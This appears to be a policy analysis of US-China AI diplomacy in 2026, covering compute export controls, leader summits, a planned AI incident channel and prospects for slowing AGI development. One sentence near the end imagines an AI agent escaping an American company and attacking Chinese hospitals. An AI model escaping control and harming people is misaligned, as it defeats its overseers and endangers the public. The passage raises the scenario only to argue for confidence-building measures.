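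*Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December by the research firm Rhodium Group, suggests how much the United States could limit Chinese companies' access to compute. It compares strict controls with a policy that lets Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud providers. The figures show how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies under each policy.

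| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits on rented compute, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| Rented compute through American providers | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Strict controls would matter most if China failed to expand its own production. If Chinese leaders expect to succeed, they may put up with a few bad years. The threat of controls could even lead them to build factories faster, as Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, and other opponents of tighter controls predict.

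Pressure could also confirm the fears that make China reluctant to negotiate. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the superpowers took to coordinate on nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is only one remark, but anyone who thinks that way will see a threat to throttle China as evidence that the Americans want to win, whatever they say about safety.

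The threat therefore has to come with a believable promise to stop. So far the United States has mostly applied pressure without offering a bargain. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Rhodium reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule, so Bessent's department was tightening controls while he led the AI talks with China. In the remarks AsiaOne reports, he defended the controls and the American lead, and did not offer to relax either in return for Chinese restraint.

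Rhodium expects the administration to end up between the two policies, partly because the administration fears Chinese retaliation. That might be the worst position for bargaining, since half-enforced controls could alarm China without convincing its leaders that they would lose a race. Goldstein and Salib are probably right that China won't accept permanent second place. If so, threatening China can't replace offering it better terms, such as a promise by both countries to forgo superintelligence.

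### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by an American president in nine years. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, credits the meeting with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic.

More specific proposals came in September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that the Americans suggested a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. On 24 September China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

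Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI as the seventh of eight items. The two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next session in November. China's account of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, added that AI "must be kept under human control".

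The American version is nearly identical, except that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, which could cause trouble later, because a treaty to ban "super intelligence" in his sense would also ban chatbots.

Chinese commentary suggested a more ambitious agenda for November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a 2 October post by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side as saying that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics at the next session. The post proposes that they agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and on rules for which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and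 what happens if it doesn't.

On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. A month later Bessent said that work on a new round had begun and that the two governments were building a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. It is not clear whether the session due in November took place.

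Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day, jacquesthibs reports, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little.

Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said that no *major* military operation should begin without a human being involved. This rule is much weaker, because it would allow an AI to choose targets by itself once a person had approved the operation. Both versions are Bessent's account of the talks. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work more than a week after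 the meeting.

None of this limits the development of AGI. Either country could train a superintelligence without breaking any promise it made in 2026. Bessent's rule concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not apply to a company whose AI was designing its own successor. China's September statement about human control could in principle rule out a system that nobody can control, but it includes no test for identifying such systems, and both governments already say they intend to keep control.

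### Whether a slowdown is attainable

Most analysts who wrote about the talks did not expect a slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published before the September summit, adds in its full title that readers shouldn't count them out either. Gewirtz and Sheehan's *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) says the two countries "aren’t ready to slow down" but have plenty to talk about.

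Zhang and Du are more pessimistic about slowing down because they consider the contest a prisoner's dilemma. If they are right, better communication might prevent accidents but would not remove the temptation to race. If the two countries are in a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman believe, talks that clarify each side's intentions could eventually lead to restraint.

Lonergan compares the dialogue with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and prevent accidental escalation. She thinks it is a mistake to judge it as arms control, since it has no means of enforcement or verification and leaves the balance of AI power unchanged. As a confidence-building measure, a working incident channel would be a real achievement. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese hospitals, a quick call could stop China from mistaking the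 attack for an act of war.

The Cold War also shows that such measures can come before limits on weapons, though the limits may take years to follow. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963. In 1971 they agreed to warn each other of accidents that might involve a nuclear explosion, and in 1972 they signed their first agreements to limit nuclear missiles and missile defences. A similar nine-year wait would be too long if AGI arrives within a few years.

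Negotiators could shorten the wait by preparing limits before their leaders are ready to accept them. Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin on 24 November that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would get both governments used to regulating companies before an accident happens, though they would not stop anyone from building AGI. The Center for American Progress warns that key groups may not work on pacing until at least one government calls it a possibility. Trump and Xi could do so when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
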